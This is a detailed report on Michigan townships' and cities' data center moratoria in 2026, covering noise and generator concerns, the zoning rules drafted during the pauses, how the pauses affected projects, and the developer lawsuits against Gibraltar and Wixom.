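The Citizens Research Council of Michigan considers many fears about data centers overstated, but it calls noise the most concerning harm they cause. Fans and other cooling equipment run day and night, including weekends, so neighbors get no quiet periods. Noise is one of the main complaints about data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, where some residents were bothered by low-frequency sound that is officially inaudible.

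A data center could meet an ordinary noise limit while its neighbors still notice a low hum or vibration. Sound meters usually report A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. An acoustic engineer can also take C-weighted measurements, which give low frequencies more weight.

Differences in decibels also look smaller than they are. Saline Township's draft noise ordinance allows 65 decibels, which is ten times the sound energy of the 55 allowed by the consent judgment. Most people hear that difference as a doubling of loudness. Nobody can measure the campus's operating noise until it opens, so it is unknown whether 55 decibels will satisfy the neighbors.

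The Citizens Research Council of Michigan recommends a detailed study by an engineer who knows data centers before approval, and monitoring afterward. It thinks officials can protect residents but admits that experts have not settled on the best rules. A developer who must meet a noise limit before construction can move or enclose the equipment, or choose quieter fans. These changes are likely to cost more after the building opens.

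Neighbors of Google's site told officials in October 2026 that construction noise and dust were already affecting them, House reported. The council expects construction to last a year or more and to be the most disruptive phase of a hyperscale project. A township can limit working hours and truck routes in a development agreement, but it has to send someone to check that the limits are followed.

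### Generators and waste heat

Data centers keep backup generators, usually diesel or natural gas, for power failures. Running all of them as much as their permits allow could seriously harm local air quality, but they seldom run. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University studied 92 data centers in Northern Virginia and found that they emitted less than 5 percent of what their permits allowed and contributed less than 2 percent of the region's air pollution, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan.

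Those figures are reassuring for a region as a whole, but less so for a house beside a row of generators on a test day. They also do not cover on-site power plants that run continuously. Developers in other states have built gas plants because they could not get a grid connection quickly enough. Nobody had proposed this in Michigan by September 2026, but the council thinks a shortage of grid capacity could make it attractive.

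EGLE also regulates generator emissions. Small engines can be exempt from its permits, but not if their combined emissions are too high. If 50 generators each emitted one ton of nitrogen oxides a year, they would together exceed the 40-ton threshold, and the developer would need a permit for the whole group. Most of the air pollution from a grid-powered data center comes from power plants, often in another community.

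The evidence on waste heat is newer. The council reports research suggesting that a large data center or cluster could raise temperatures in the surrounding neighborhood by as much as 5°F on a hot day. There is no settled way to predict the effect at a particular site. Some communities elsewhere have written or proposed heat rules, but nobody has yet put one into practice. A nearby greenhouse or district heating system could use some of the heat, as a project in Lansing has proposed.

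### What a zoning board can control

The table sets out who regulates each harm and what a city or township can do about it.

| Concern | Main regulator | Local role |
|---|---|---|
| Electric rates | Public Service Commission | Ask for evidence that other customers will not pay |
| Grid reliability | Public Service Commission and federal energy regulators | Confirm that the utility can serve the site |
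| Water withdrawals | EGLE | Check local water capacity; seek a commitment on cooling |
| Wastewater | EGLE | Control discharges to the local sewer |
| Generator emissions | EGLE, under the federal Clean Air Act | Seek limits on testing hours; examine any on-site power plant closely |
| Noise and light | City or township | Set limits and enforce them |
| Waste heat | No established regulator | Require a study or plan |
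| Construction disruption | Mostly city or township | Limit hours, dust and truck routes |

The Citizens Research Council of Michigan concludes that boards should spend their limited time on noise, light, heat and construction, because state and federal agencies already handle most of the rest. The advice is sensible for a township with a part-time board, but it assumes that those agencies do their work well. Nessel complains that the commission did not, and her filings give residents some reason to doubt that the state will protect customers.

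A local pause would not solve that problem, because DTE's rates do not depend on whether a customer's township has approved a data center. If the Saline Township or Google contracts raise costs, households in townships that adopted a pause will pay the increase too. Residents can still comment to the commission, as thousands did before it approved the Saline Township deal.

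## The zoning rules written during the pauses

Local boards cannot set electric rates or approve large water withdrawals, so they used their pauses mainly to decide where data centers may go and what standards they must meet. The work often took longer than officials had planned. Genoa, Solon, Williamstown and Lenox townships adopted pauses in February 2026 and were still working on rules in July or August. The city of Mason finished in four weeks, but it had started the work before its pause.

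### How long new rules take

A township must still follow the usual procedure for changing its zoning ordinance during a pause. In Oakland Township, a suburb north of Detroit, the formal steps took 86 days even though no developer had proposed a data center. The planning commission voted on 3 March to send a draft to the township board (Almond, 2026, *Oakland University contemplates new data center*). The board held a first reading on 28 April and scheduled the second for 12 May (Oakland Township, 2026, *Notice of Public Hearing*). Baldori Law reports that the board adopted the rules that day as Ordinance 114 and that they took effect on 28 May.

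Girard Township, in Branch County, moved much faster. Its planning commission held a hearing on 2 July, and the board voted unanimously for new rules the following week, according to *Girard Township adopts strict zoning regulations for data centers* (Briscoe, 2026).

The table lists the steps in order, with the time limits in Michigan's zoning and planning acts.

| Step | Time limit in state law | Example |
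|---|---|---|
| Study and drafting | None | Williamstown had a draft 47 days after adopting its pause; Genoa discussed a preliminary one after 14 weeks |
| Master plan amendment, if needed | 42 days for neighboring governments and others to comment, then a hearing | Ann Arbor Township expected its review of the plan and ordinances to take about nine months |
| Planning commission hearing | At least 15 days' notice | Genoa's staff asked to postpone theirs in June |
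| Planning commission recommendation | None | Cascade's commission voted on the night of its hearing |
| County review, for townships | Up to 30 days, unless the county waives it | — |
| Board or council vote | None | Oakland's board adopted its rules ten weeks after the recommendation |
| Publication and effect | Notice within 15 days; in force at least 7 days later | Oakland's rules took effect 16 days after adoption |

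At Oakland Township's pace, a six-month pause of about 180 days leaves about 94 days for study and drafting. That is enough time if staff start immediately and only the zoning text has to change, but it is probably too short if the master plan needs amending first.

Genoa Township's staff had begun drafting an ordinance before the vote on the township's six-month pause. On 9 March a township planner told the planning commission that the ordinance had to allow data centers somewhere, so commissioners would have to decide where, according to the township's minutes. The chairman asked what data centers would bring and was told tax revenue but few jobs. Anema, the municipal lawyer, gives the example of the Switch data center in Gaines Township, near Grand Rapids, which promised 103 jobs by December 2021 and reported 43.

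Two months later the commission was discussing a preliminary draft, and residents were still suggesting limits on noise, lighting and the number of buildings, according to Genoa Township's *Unapproved Minutes* (2026). The commissioners also considered how the ordinance should treat redevelopment. Staff planned to bring the ordinance back in June, then asked to postpone the hearing. On 17 August the township board's agenda included an extension of the pause and up to $10,000 to measure existing sound levels.

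Williamstown Township got a draft sooner, in recommended rules from its consultants dated 30 March. Almost five months later, the planning commission postponed the rules so it could compare them with a Michigan Townships Association model. The early draft did not save much time, because commissioners still had to agree on it.

Some officials expected that writing the rules could take longer than the initial pauses. When Lyon Township's board adopted a six-month pause, one trustee said, "It's optimistic to think this can all get done in six months," according to WHMI's *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects*. The trustee did not think colleagues would object to an extension. Almira Township's board expected its rules to take up to a year but chose an initial pause of six months.

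A community can also write rules without a pause. Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, rejected a moratorium in May, a day before Meridian Township adopted one, Michigan Public reported. On 16 November, an advisory committee presented Lowell's board with a proposed ordinance of nearly 30 pages (Meyer, 2026, *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*). The work had taken at least as long as a typical pause, and a developer could have applied under the old zoning during those six months.

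### Mason's four weeks

Mason's city council adopted its pause on 6 January. On 2 February it approved a new zoning district for data centers, with rules on noise, screening and setbacks (the distance between a building and the property line). It lifted the pause the next day. Dozens of residents spoke at a contentious meeting before the vote, according to WKAR's *Mason passes new rules for data centers over public outcry* (2026). City officials had begun the zoning work in late 2025, so the pause covered only the end of it.

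Opponents responded with a referendum drive. The Michigan Zoning Enabling Act provides for zoning referendums in townships and counties but not in cities, so any right to one in Mason would have to come from the city's charter.

Some residents had worried that the rules would invite data centers. In August the city reported that a landowner in neighboring Vevay Township had applied to have land for a proposed data center annexed into Mason. According to Baldori Law, the city was still waiting for the State Boundary Commission to decide whether the application was complete. If the annexation goes through, the council could apply the new district to the land. The request fits the residents' fear, but the site might have attracted a developer even without the rules.

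A zoning district has no effect until officials put land in it. Saline Township's industrial district contained no land, and that became evidence against the township. A city that adopts a data center district and then refuses every request to use it could face a similar claim.

### Oakland Township's Ordinance 114

Ordinance 114 amended Oakland Township's zoning ordinance to define data centers, make them a special land use in the Research-Development district, and add a section of standards for them.

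Because of the definition, a zoning administrator no longer has to decide whether a data center is a kind of warehouse. The district listing gives data centers a place in the township, which should help against a claim of exclusionary zoning if the district contains suitable land. From the standards, a developer knows what to design for, and officials have specific grounds for refusing a project that falls short.

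A developer with land in the Research-Development district can now apply for special land use approval, and officials will review the proposal against both the new standards and the general standards for special land uses. A developer with farmland would first need to have it rezoned.

This approach closely follows Anema's advice to township officials. He tells them to write an ordinance before an application arrives, to allow data centers in some places but not everywhere, and to use special land use review with measurable standards. Donald Mende, the township's planning coordinator, told Almond that the planning commission wanted controls in place first because other communities had received proposals before they had any.

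The University of Michigan guide proposes reviewing all large industrial buildings this way. Sarah Mills, who helped write it, said that battery factories were the focus a couple of years ago and that communities had reacted to each new use as it came, according to WKAR's *Michigan towns grappling with data centers get new planning guide* (2026). Ordinance 114 covers only data centers, so Oakland Township may have to write another ordinance for the next industry. However, a narrow ordinance is quicker to write and does not add a review for ordinary factories.

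### Which data centers, and where

Many of the moratoria treated a server room and a hyperscale campus alike, but the drafts that followed often separate them. Solon Township's fifth draft, *An Ordinance to Amend the Zoning Ordinance of the Township of Solon* (2026), separately defines an accessory data center as one that serves the main use of a property. A township can then regulate a hospital's server room differently from a data center that sells computing nationwide.

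A draft for New Haven, *High Demand Facilities Zoning Ordinance Language* (2026), defines four classes of facility. It allows large-scale data centers and "high resource demand" facilities only in the industrial district, and small-scale data centers in the industrial and business districts. Accessory data centers may accompany an approved main use, but the draft left blank the districts where they would be allowed. Lenox and Dexter townships used the same "high resource demand" label in their own proposals, so some of the shared wording in the moratoria seems to have carried over into the permanent rules.

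Williamstown Township's draft *Data Center Regulations* (2026) classifies data centers partly by electric power, with a threshold of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15 percent of the power of a 100-megawatt data center. A figure in kilowatts is easier to check than a word like "large-scale," and it still works if a company fits more powerful computers into the same building. The draft requires hyperscale projects to go through a planned development process.

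Dexter Township has a harder problem with location. Its *Data Center Ordinance Draft* (2026) would make data centers a special land use in the commercial district, but many commercial parcels are scattered among homes in the countryside and around the lakes. The township's planners therefore suggested an overlay, an extra set of zoning rules for a chosen part of the map. They identified about 112.5 acres of commercial land near Dexter-Pinckney and North Territorial roads. That could hold a small data center or a single large building, but it is less than half of the 250 acres planned for construction in Saline Township. The planners warned that developers would probably ask to enlarge the overlay.

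Girard Township's ordinance leaves even less choice of site because it restricts data centers to industrial land. Briscoe reported that the township has only one industrial parcel, and officials acknowledged that this limits data centers to a single site. An ordinance that allows one usable site is easier to defend in court than one that allows none, but the defense would weaken if the parcel's owner built something else or if a hyperscale project could not fit there.

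### Noise, setbacks and proof from the developer

Girard's planning director, Jessika Cole, said the old rules covered only basic setbacks and parking. A data center would have faced no specific limits on noise, heat or light.

Williamstown's draft would limit noise to 45 A-weighted decibels, ten fewer than the consent judgment allows in Saline Township. A strict limit protects neighbors, but one that no developer could meet might count as a de facto ban. If traffic beside a site already produces 50 decibels, a developer can't bring the total down to 45, and an inspector would struggle to separate the data center's noise from the road's. Genoa's proposed sound measurements would give its planners a baseline before they choose a limit.

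The University of Michigan guide advises communities to regulate noise and light directly instead of relying on large setbacks, which can greatly increase the land a project needs. A square group of buildings 1,000 feet on each side covers 23 acres. It needs a 33-acre site with a 100-foot setback on all sides, and a 92-acre site with a 500-foot setback. A township that requires large setbacks to save farmland could end up taking more of it out of production, and the hum might still reach the nearest house.

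The guide also recommends vegetative screening, dark-sky lighting and a decommissioning agreement. The agreement would require a financial guarantee for removing the buildings and equipment when the data center closes, because a bankrupt owner may be unable to pay for the work. Officials can ask for other written commitments, such as running backup generators only during power failures and scheduled tests.

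A model ordinance in Howell Township's files requires developers to show that a project meets the data center standards to get site plan approval. Each township would fill in its own minimum or maximum lot size and the share of the lot that buildings may cover, and a developer could reasonably ask how it chose those numbers. An optional clause sends projects that exceed the size limits to a separate planned unit development process.

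In a May memo, Howell Township's planner explained which of residents' proposals the draft zoning rules could include. The planner wrote that a ban on asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements belonged in a separate township policy, and rejected making developers send out hearing notices because that is the township's job. The planner was willing to increase the notification distance for data centers from 300 feet to 1,500. Around a square 300-acre site, that would expand the surrounding notification area from about 106 acres to about 660.

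Payments for parks or fire trucks are also difficult to require through zoning. According to the University of Michigan guide, agreements for such payments are easier to enforce if the community gives something in return, such as a property tax reduction. Saline Township obtained its $14 million by settling a lawsuit, and it could not simply have required the same amount from the next developer by ordinance.

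### Why residents cannot petition against a special land use

Township voters can petition for a referendum when their board adopts or amends a zoning ordinance, and a rezoning counts as an amendment. The zoning act gives voters no referendum on a special land use approval, because officials are applying existing standards to one property rather than changing the law. Anema lists this as an advantage that special land use review gives local governments.

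Oakland Township residents who object to data centers in the Research-Development district therefore had to act when the board adopted Ordinance 114, before there was any known project to oppose. If a developer applies later, residents can argue at a hearing that the proposal fails the standards, and some may be able to challenge an approval in court, but they cannot put it to a vote.

The zoning act gives opponents 30 days from publication to file a petition. Cascade Township's attorney described the process to its board in April, according to Citizen Portal's *Township board adopts zoning amendments targeting data centers, enabling short-term moratorium* (2026), an automated summary of the meeting. Opponents must first give notice of their intent within a week of publication. They then need signatures equal to 15 percent of the votes cast in the township for governor at the last election.

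Rezoning gives township residents more chances to stop a project, because the board can refuse more freely and voters may be able to overturn an approval. It also leaves developers less certain of the rules. Special land use review is more predictable, but if officials have written weak standards, neither they nor the voters can easily fix them after a qualifying application arrives.

A referendum can also take as long as a pause. Cascade's board adopted a completely new zoning ordinance on 11 February, and opponents petitioned to put it on the 4 August ballot. The 1989 ordinance remained in effect in the meantime, according to Cascade Township's *Zoning Ordinance Referendum* (2026). If residents petitioned for a referendum on data center rules adopted at the end of a six-month pause, the township would have to extend the pause or accept applications under the old rules for months.

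### Where the February pauses stood in December

Almond reported that the city council of Rochester Hills, a suburb north of Detroit, voted unanimously on 23 February for a 180-day pause. That brings the known February votes to at least 19 and the total by 27 February to at least 37. The city had no recent applications, and planning director Sara Roediger said that a health company's data center had operated there for decades without trouble. Her staff planned to study other communities' rules and meet a data center company to discuss noise.

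The table shows the status of the pauses in early December 2026, including York Township's, which its board adopted in March. "Running" means the original term continues into 2027, unless the board has ended it early by adopting rules. "Initial term over" means the pause has expired, unless the board extended it. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts of the vote.

| Community | Status | End date | Work on rules |
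|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Heights | Running | February 2027 | Part of a rewrite of the whole zoning code |
| Sharon Township | Running | 5 February 2027 | — |
| South Lyon | Running | February 2027 | — |
| Erie Township | Running | February or March 2027 | — |
| Ann Arbor Township | Running | February 2027 | Subcommittee reviewing the master plan and ordinances |
| Eagle Township | Running | 17 February 2027 | — |
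| Big Rapids Township | Running | February 2027 | — |
| Williamstown Township | Running | 25 February 2027 | Planning commission postponed the draft in August |
| Marengo Township | Running | February or March 2027 | — |
| Solon Township | Extended | 9 February 2027 | Fifth draft in May |
| Genoa Township | Initial term over; extension on the August agenda | August 2026, or about February 2027 if extended | Preliminary draft in May; hearing postponed in June |
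| Cascade Township | Initial term over | August 2026; up to six more months allowed | Subcommittee formed; no data center standards by late April |
| Lenox Township | Maximum term over | Early October 2026 | Planning commission recommended an ordinance in July |
| Caledonia Township | Initial term over | About 1 July 2026 | — |
| Hayes Township | Initial term over | August 2026 | — |
| Lodi Township | Initial term over | 10 August 2026 | Board referred amendments to its consultants and planning commission |
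| Dexter Township | Initial term over | Mid-August 2026 | Draft under review in June |
| Rochester Hills | Initial term over | August 2026 | Staff studying other communities' rules |
| York Township | Initial term over | September 2026 | — |
| Holly Township | — | — | — |

Cascade's board introduced its April amendments 7–0 on 25 March under a title that mentions regulating data centers (Cascade Township, 2026), and adopted them on 22 April. Despite the title, the amendments are not data center rules. At the planning commission's hearing on 16 March, the township's lawyer, Laura Genovich, said the data center subcommittee had not yet met.

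According to Cascade Township's *Planning Commission Minutes* (2026), Genovich explained that the amendment would only let the board pause new or existing land uses by resolution, for up to 12 months with one extension of up to six months. The only resident who spoke at the hearing talked about Costco. At the April meeting, staff still expected to bring back data center regulations after consulting utilities and others. Cascade had made future pauses easier to adopt and defend but had not yet decided what rules data centers would have to follow.

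Lenox came closer to finishing its rules. Its planning commission recommended an ordinance on 27 July, though the subject was still on the commission's agenda on 24 August. The pause was due to end by early October, so the board had only a few weeks left to adopt the rules before then.

Dexter had a similar problem. In late June the township expected to spend the "coming months" refining its draft, and the next planning commission meeting was on 28 July, less than three weeks before the pause was due to end. Without an extension, a developer could have applied in late August under the old ordinance. Genoa may also have had a gap. If its six-month pause ran from the vote on 2 February, it ended 15 days before the board was due to consider an extension.

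The pauses still running all end within a few weeks of each other in February and March 2027. Oakland Township's rules took effect 86 days after its planning commission recommended them. At that pace, Sterling Heights would have needed a recommendation by about 9 November to have rules in force when its pause ends, and Williamstown would have needed one by 1 December. Boards that missed those dates will have to move faster than Oakland did or extend their pauses beyond a year, when lawyers expect judges to become more skeptical.

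## Effects on projects and the developers' lawsuits

Pauses clearly held up data centers in Gibraltar, Wixom and Garfield Township, and developers sued Gibraltar and Wixom within ten days of each other in August 2026. In other communities, the developer withdrew, already had an approval that the pause did not cover, or had never applied. The University of Michigan did not need local approval.

| Project | Local pause | What happened | Likely effect of the pause |
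|---|---|---|---|
| Howell Township | November 2025 | Developer withdrew in December 2025 and may return | Probably part of the reason |
| Prologis, Washington Township | None when the developer withdrew | Developer withdrew in May 2026 | None |
| Deep Green, Lansing | July 2026 | Developer withdrew in April 2026 | None |
| Project Flex, Lyon Township | March 2026 | Final site plan due before planners in September 2026 | Little or none |
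| University of Michigan, Ypsilanti Township | Water in April 2026; power lines in August 2026 | University is going ahead | Possible delay in getting water and power |
| Raeden, Gibraltar | March 2026 | Developer sued in August 2026 | Stopped the city's review |
| Wixom Industrial One, Wixom | March 2026 | Council refused a waiver; developer sued in August 2026 | Stopped the city's review |
| Small data center, Garfield Township | August 2026 | Applicant must wait | Delayed the project |

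### Developers who withdrew

Howell Township's board adopted its pause while considering a request to rezone farmland for a data center. Some people had called the pause worthless. One official replied that it would give the township a chance to find the right place for this kind of zoning, according to WHMI's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*.

The board was due to hold a hearing and vote on the rezoning on 8 December 2025. The developer withdrew a few hours beforehand, and the board met anyway to accept the withdrawal, according to ClickOnDetroit's *‘Super happy’* (2025).

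Christopher Patterson, the township's attorney, told Planet Detroit (2025) that the board could still have rezoned the land during the pause, but that the site plan could not have moved forward unless the developer asked for a waiver. The developer may have expected to lose the rezoning vote, or it may have seen little point in winning if it could not build for months. Its message to the township fits the second explanation better, because the zoning administrator, Jonathan Hohenstein, understood from it that the developer would apply again once the new rules were complete.

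The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, which expects many developers to go elsewhere rather than wait, counts Howell Township as a case of deterrence.

Developers do not always give their full reasons for leaving. In Washington Township, north of Detroit, the real estate company Prologis withdrew its request to rezone 312 acres on 19 May 2026. Like Howell Township's developer, it said it would wait for an ordinance on data centers, according to Lada (2026). But Washington Township had no moratorium at the time, and its clerk was only proposing one.

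Planet Detroit later reported that Prologis had withdrawn after DTE said it could not supply enough power for the 800-megawatt campus. The township supervisor, Sam Previti, had told DTE in an email that he was "excited" to facilitate the project before he imposed a moratorium.

Lansing also adopted its moratorium after the developer had withdrawn. Michigan Public reported that Deep Green, an AI company, dropped its plan for a downtown data center in April and that council members received a draft moratorium later that month. They did not adopt one until July.

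A community can also stop a project through ordinary review. In Allen Park, a Detroit suburb, the planning commission postponed its vote on a 26-megawatt data center three times and then denied the site plan, according to *Michigan Data Centers* (Davidson, 2026).

Howell Township is therefore the only one of these four places where a pause could have driven the developer away. Pauses may have deterred other developers from applying, but companies usually leave no public record when they decide against a township. Developers had asked about land in Solon and Caledonia townships before the pauses there, but they might have lost interest even without them.

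### Pauses that met no project

Many local governments adopted pauses when they had no application pending. Northville's community development director, Justin Quagliata, told WXYZ that the city wanted to act before an application arrived and prevent "potentially an unwanted use." *Michigan Moratoria* has a field for affected projects, and some entries list none. Its entry for Bruce Township attributes the pause to a wave of development across southeast Michigan rather than to any local proposal.

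These pauses can still affect later projects through the rules that follow them. Clark Township reportedly drafted an ordinance to ban commercial and hyperscale data centers and cryptocurrency mines. It would allow only limited data centers that serve another use on the same property. If the board adopts that draft, a one-year pause will have led to a permanent ban, which a developer could challenge as exclusionary zoning.

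### Project Flex in Lyon Township

Lyon Township's pause came after its planning commission voted unanimously in September 2025 to conditionally approve a large data center, Project Flex. The developer, Verrus, plans to build on 172 acres in New Hudson, according to *Project Flex Developer to Go Back Before Lyon Township Planners in September* (Rajkovic, 2026).

The board almost certainly voted for the pause on 2 March 2026. WHMI, which covered the meeting, reported the next day that the board had paused new applications through 8 September. Michigan Public placed the pause in May, but the September end date is six months after the March vote. WHMI also reported that the pause was unlikely to affect Project Flex because of its earlier approval.

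Verrus still needed approval of its final site plan. On 27 May its attorney, Benjamin Bayram, argued in a letter to the township that the industrial zoning permitted data centers by right. He wrote that the township should therefore check only technical compliance, and that its repeated requests for more documents went too far. WXYZ reported that the developer was threatening to sue. The township board had meanwhile denied the developer a stormwater easement.

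One resident, Melissa Noble, accused the developer of blackmailing the township. Verrus said it had met all the township's requirements after extensive studies of water use, noise and traffic, according to CBS News Detroit's *Residents push back against proposed data center in Lyon Township, Michigan*.

By July Verrus was preparing its fourth application, WXYZ reported. On 14 September, six days after the pause was to end, the planning commission was due to consider what the company hoped was the final plan. Even if the township had treated the resubmitted plan as a new application, the pause would have delayed Verrus only a little. Ordinary review had by then lasted a year since the conditional approval, twice as long as the pause.

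### The university's project in Ypsilanti Township

Because the University of Michigan is exempt from local zoning, Ypsilanti Township looked for other ways to delay the university's computing center. *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium* (LeClaire, 2026) reports that the university bought nearly 20 acres on Textile Road in October 2024 and about 125 more in June 2025. Tom's Hardware gave the site's size as 124 acres, which probably leaves out the first purchase. Doug Winters, the township's legal adviser, said that officials learned the full scope of the plans only in July 2025.

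In April 2026, at the township's request, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority approved a 12-month pause on new water and sewer service for hyperscale and mid-size data centers and other large computing facilities. The pause applies until the authority completes several studies, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*. Two members of the authority's board, Brenda Stumbo and Gloria Peterson, also sit on the township board.

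The authority estimated that its wastewater plant had 4 million to 5 million gallons a day to spare. The university's project could use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day, and a data center that Thor Equities proposed in neighboring Augusta Township could use one million. These two known proposals would take less than 40 percent of the spare capacity even if all their water went down the sewer. Stumbo, the township supervisor, said that two large data centers could use up the authority's capacity "just like that." Two data centers like Google's, at three million gallons a day each, could exceed the spare capacity.

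The age of the authority's wastewater master plan, which dates from 2018, is a better reason for a study. The authority's pause may matter more to Thor Equities than a zoning pause would, because Augusta Township's board had already approved the rezoning for the company's project.

On 18 August, about a week after the university announced that it had chosen the Textile Road site, the township board voted unanimously for a 180-day pause on "major electric utility infrastructure." According to Gardner (2026), *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center*, the project would need a DTE substation and perhaps new transmission corridors and towers. Winters told LeClaire that the township needed the time to check whether its land-use rules suited the project. 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* called the pause a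 delaying tactic.

The university expects to use about 50 megawatts at first and eventually 100. It says this is less than a tenth of what a typical commercial data center uses, but that is true only of campuses that use more than a gigawatt, such as the one in Saline Township. Raeden's commercial project in Gibraltar would also use 100 megawatts.

Planet Detroit reported that the university had threatened legal action over a utility moratorium that could delay the project. If the university sues the township, it can cite the board's 31 March vote to oppose the project anywhere in the township, which makes it harder for the board to present the August pause as a neutral study. The pause on electrical infrastructure ends in mid-February 2027 unless the board extends it.

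### Raeden's suit against Gibraltar

Raeden, a data center developer, wants to convert an existing building on the former McLouth Steel property in Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people. It has agreed to buy the property from Cal Realty if the city approves the project. Raeden applied for site plan approval in February 2026, and on 9 March the city council adopted a one-year pause.

Raeden and Cal Realty sued in federal court on 17 August, and the court assigned the case to Judge Robert White. They allege that the city unfairly singled out their project to avoid reviewing an application it had received before the vote, according to Planet Detroit. Raeden's president, Jason Green, told WXYZ that the company was not trying to bypass the city's review but wanted the city to review the project under the existing code.

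Raeden had no building permit, so it probably has no vested right to the old rules. Its claim that the city targeted a pending application may therefore matter more than the date Raeden applied.

It is also unclear whether the old rules allow a data center on the site. Planet Detroit reported that they do, citing a city fact sheet. The City of Gibraltar's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists research and development facilities, technical centers and laboratories as permitted uses but does not mention data centers. The city could argue that a building full of customers' servers is none of these. Raeden could reply that the city gave this list when residents asked whether the zoning allowed data centers.

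The same document could help either side on whether the city acted in good faith. The city updated it on 31 March, three weeks after the pause began, and described the project favorably. It expected 60 to 100 full-time jobs paying at least $77,000, and water use of no more than 500 gallons a day, about 9 percent of what the site's current occupant uses. The city can argue that a council determined to block the project would probably not have advertised its benefits. Raeden can ask what threat to public health or safety justified a year's delay if officials expected so little harm.

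Nick Manolias, a resident, told Planet Detroit that a brief storm in July had knocked out the city's power for three or four days, and he doubted that the city could supply a data center as well. The companies say in their suit that the data center would generate most of its own power. That would reduce its demand on the grid, but generators that run continuously would cause noise and air pollution. The site is also across the road from Humbug Marsh, part of a national wildlife refuge.

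The city declined to comment on the lawsuit and had not responded to the complaint as of late August. No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December. The pause should end in March 2027, less than seven months after the companies sued, so the judge may not rule before it does.

### The suit against Wixom

Wixom, in Oakland County, began work on data center rules months before its pause. In November 2025 the city council told the planning commission to review the zoning ordinance. The commission discussed data centers at four meetings before the council voted 6–0 on 24 March 2026 for a six-month pause.

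The ordinance already permitted "data processing" in some commercial, office and industrial districts. It did not define data centers, and the council reasoned that they might affect their neighbors differently, according to City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium Authorizing Resolution 2026-06* (2026). The resolution let the council waive the pause for a project that would not affect health, safety and welfare.

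Wixom Industrial One had assembled 54 acres on South Wixom Road for an industrial park. The Sansone Group, a real estate firm, then approached the company about a data center. They proposed three buildings totaling 519,400 square feet. *Michigan Moratoria* also connects the Sansone Group with a possible project in York Township.

The company asked for a waiver on 14 July. Its representative compared the data center in Dowagiac, which has drawn complaints, to a "Mack truck" and his own proposal to a "Tesla." When pressed for an example of a "Tesla" data center, he gave none. After four hours, Councilman Peter Behrmann said the pause had only two months left and asked the developer to let the city finish its ordinance. The council refused the waiver unanimously, according to WHMI's *Wixom City Council Denies Request for Waiver to Data Center Moratorium*. Planet Detroit reported that the pause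 would end in August, but six months from 24 March is 24 September, which is consistent with Behrmann's statement.

Wixom Industrial One sued in federal court in Detroit on 7 August, accusing the city of violating the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act. Rajkovic (2026), in *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium*, summarized its main allegations:

- The property's zoning already allowed a data center.
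- The council imposed the pause because public opinion had turned against the project.
- The city used the company's rough site plan to draft rules so restrictive that they would rule out any data center.

The complaint presumably includes a federal claim too, because a Michigan company cannot ordinarily sue a Michigan city in federal court over state law alone. According to WXYZ, the company says it spent tens of thousands of dollars on its proposals and wants the court to lift the pause and make the city let the project proceed.

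Only 48 days of the pause remained when the company sued, so ending it early would have saved little time. The company would gain much more from review under the old rules, which allowed data processing as a permitted use. The draft rules would make every data center a special land use and add standards for noise, cooling, traffic and distance from homes.

City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance* describes the draft as allowing data centers in two industrial districts and one for industrial research offices, so the developer would have to show that the standards rule them out in practice. The city's published map of 500-foot buffers could help show whether they do. The developer's claim looks weak if the buffers leave several usable sites, and much stronger if they cover nearly all the industrial land.

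Wixom's records support its claim that it acted in good faith, since planners were at work four months before the pause. However, the council adopted the pause by resolution. Judge Ludington, who sits on the same federal district court, voided Ellington Township's wind moratorium partly because it was also adopted by resolution. His ruling does not bind the court's other judges, and Wixom's pause was shorter than Ellington's and allowed waivers.

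The council took its first step toward adopting the rules on 11 August, four days after the developer sued. Later that month it was considering finishing them and ending the pause early, which could resolve the suit, according to Planet Detroit. But the developer would have to accept the new rules, and it had already attacked the draft in court. As in Gibraltar, no ruling or settlement had been reported by early December.

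### Whether the pauses will hold up

Several lawyers expect data center moratoria to survive legal challenges. Michael Homier, who advises municipalities, told Michigan Public that communities without rules for a new land use owe it to their residents to write some, and that a moratorium is a reasonable way to get time to do so. Brian Connolly, who researches real estate at the University of Michigan, also expects the moratoria to survive. He told Planet Detroit that it was natural for a council to act only after a developer appeared, because a local government would not adopt a moratorium before it saw some threat.

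The moratoria in Gibraltar and Wixom are harder to defend than most of the February pauses because each city had an application or a proposed site, and zoning that arguably allowed a data center. A ruling against either city would not necessarily threaten a township that paused before anyone applied, but Connolly expects that a win for the developers would make municipalities hesitate to use moratoria.

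No Michigan court is known to have struck down a data center pause. Garfield Township's supervisor, Joe McManus, said in August that hasty pauses were losing in court, but his claim was premature because the Gibraltar and Wixom suits were only weeks old.

In the closest ruling on data centers, however, a federal court in October largely dismissed the developer DC BLOX's suit over Nashville's moratorium, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. That ruling depended partly on the developer's interest in the property, so it offers only limited support for Michigan's pauses.

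The city of Howell, Michigan, agreed to pay $750,000 to settle a lawsuit over its moratorium on new group homes, according to Michigan Public's *Howell settles lawsuit over ban on sober living homes* (2023). The city had imposed the moratorium after residents complained about a planned home for women recovering from addiction. The plaintiff claimed housing discrimination, which a data center developer could not do, but a developer could also try to show that officials were responding to complaints about one project.

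Connolly suspects that Raeden sued to make Gibraltar negotiate by threatening it with damages and legal fees. He also thinks the suit might be a placeholder that the company could amend if it dislikes the city's new rules. In March, Green had told Planet Detroit that he disliked litigation and that Raeden had no reason to be in Gibraltar without community support. Raeden now says that its complaint is about the city's process rather than the community.

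Both developers are plausibly using their suits to bargain for approval. Each has more to gain from an approval than from a ruling on a pause that will soon end, and Saline Township's dispute ended in a settlement. A settlement might also give Gibraltar terms like those of a community benefit agreement, which the city says it cannot legally ask Raeden for. The developer in Saline Township agreed to similar terms in the consent judgment.
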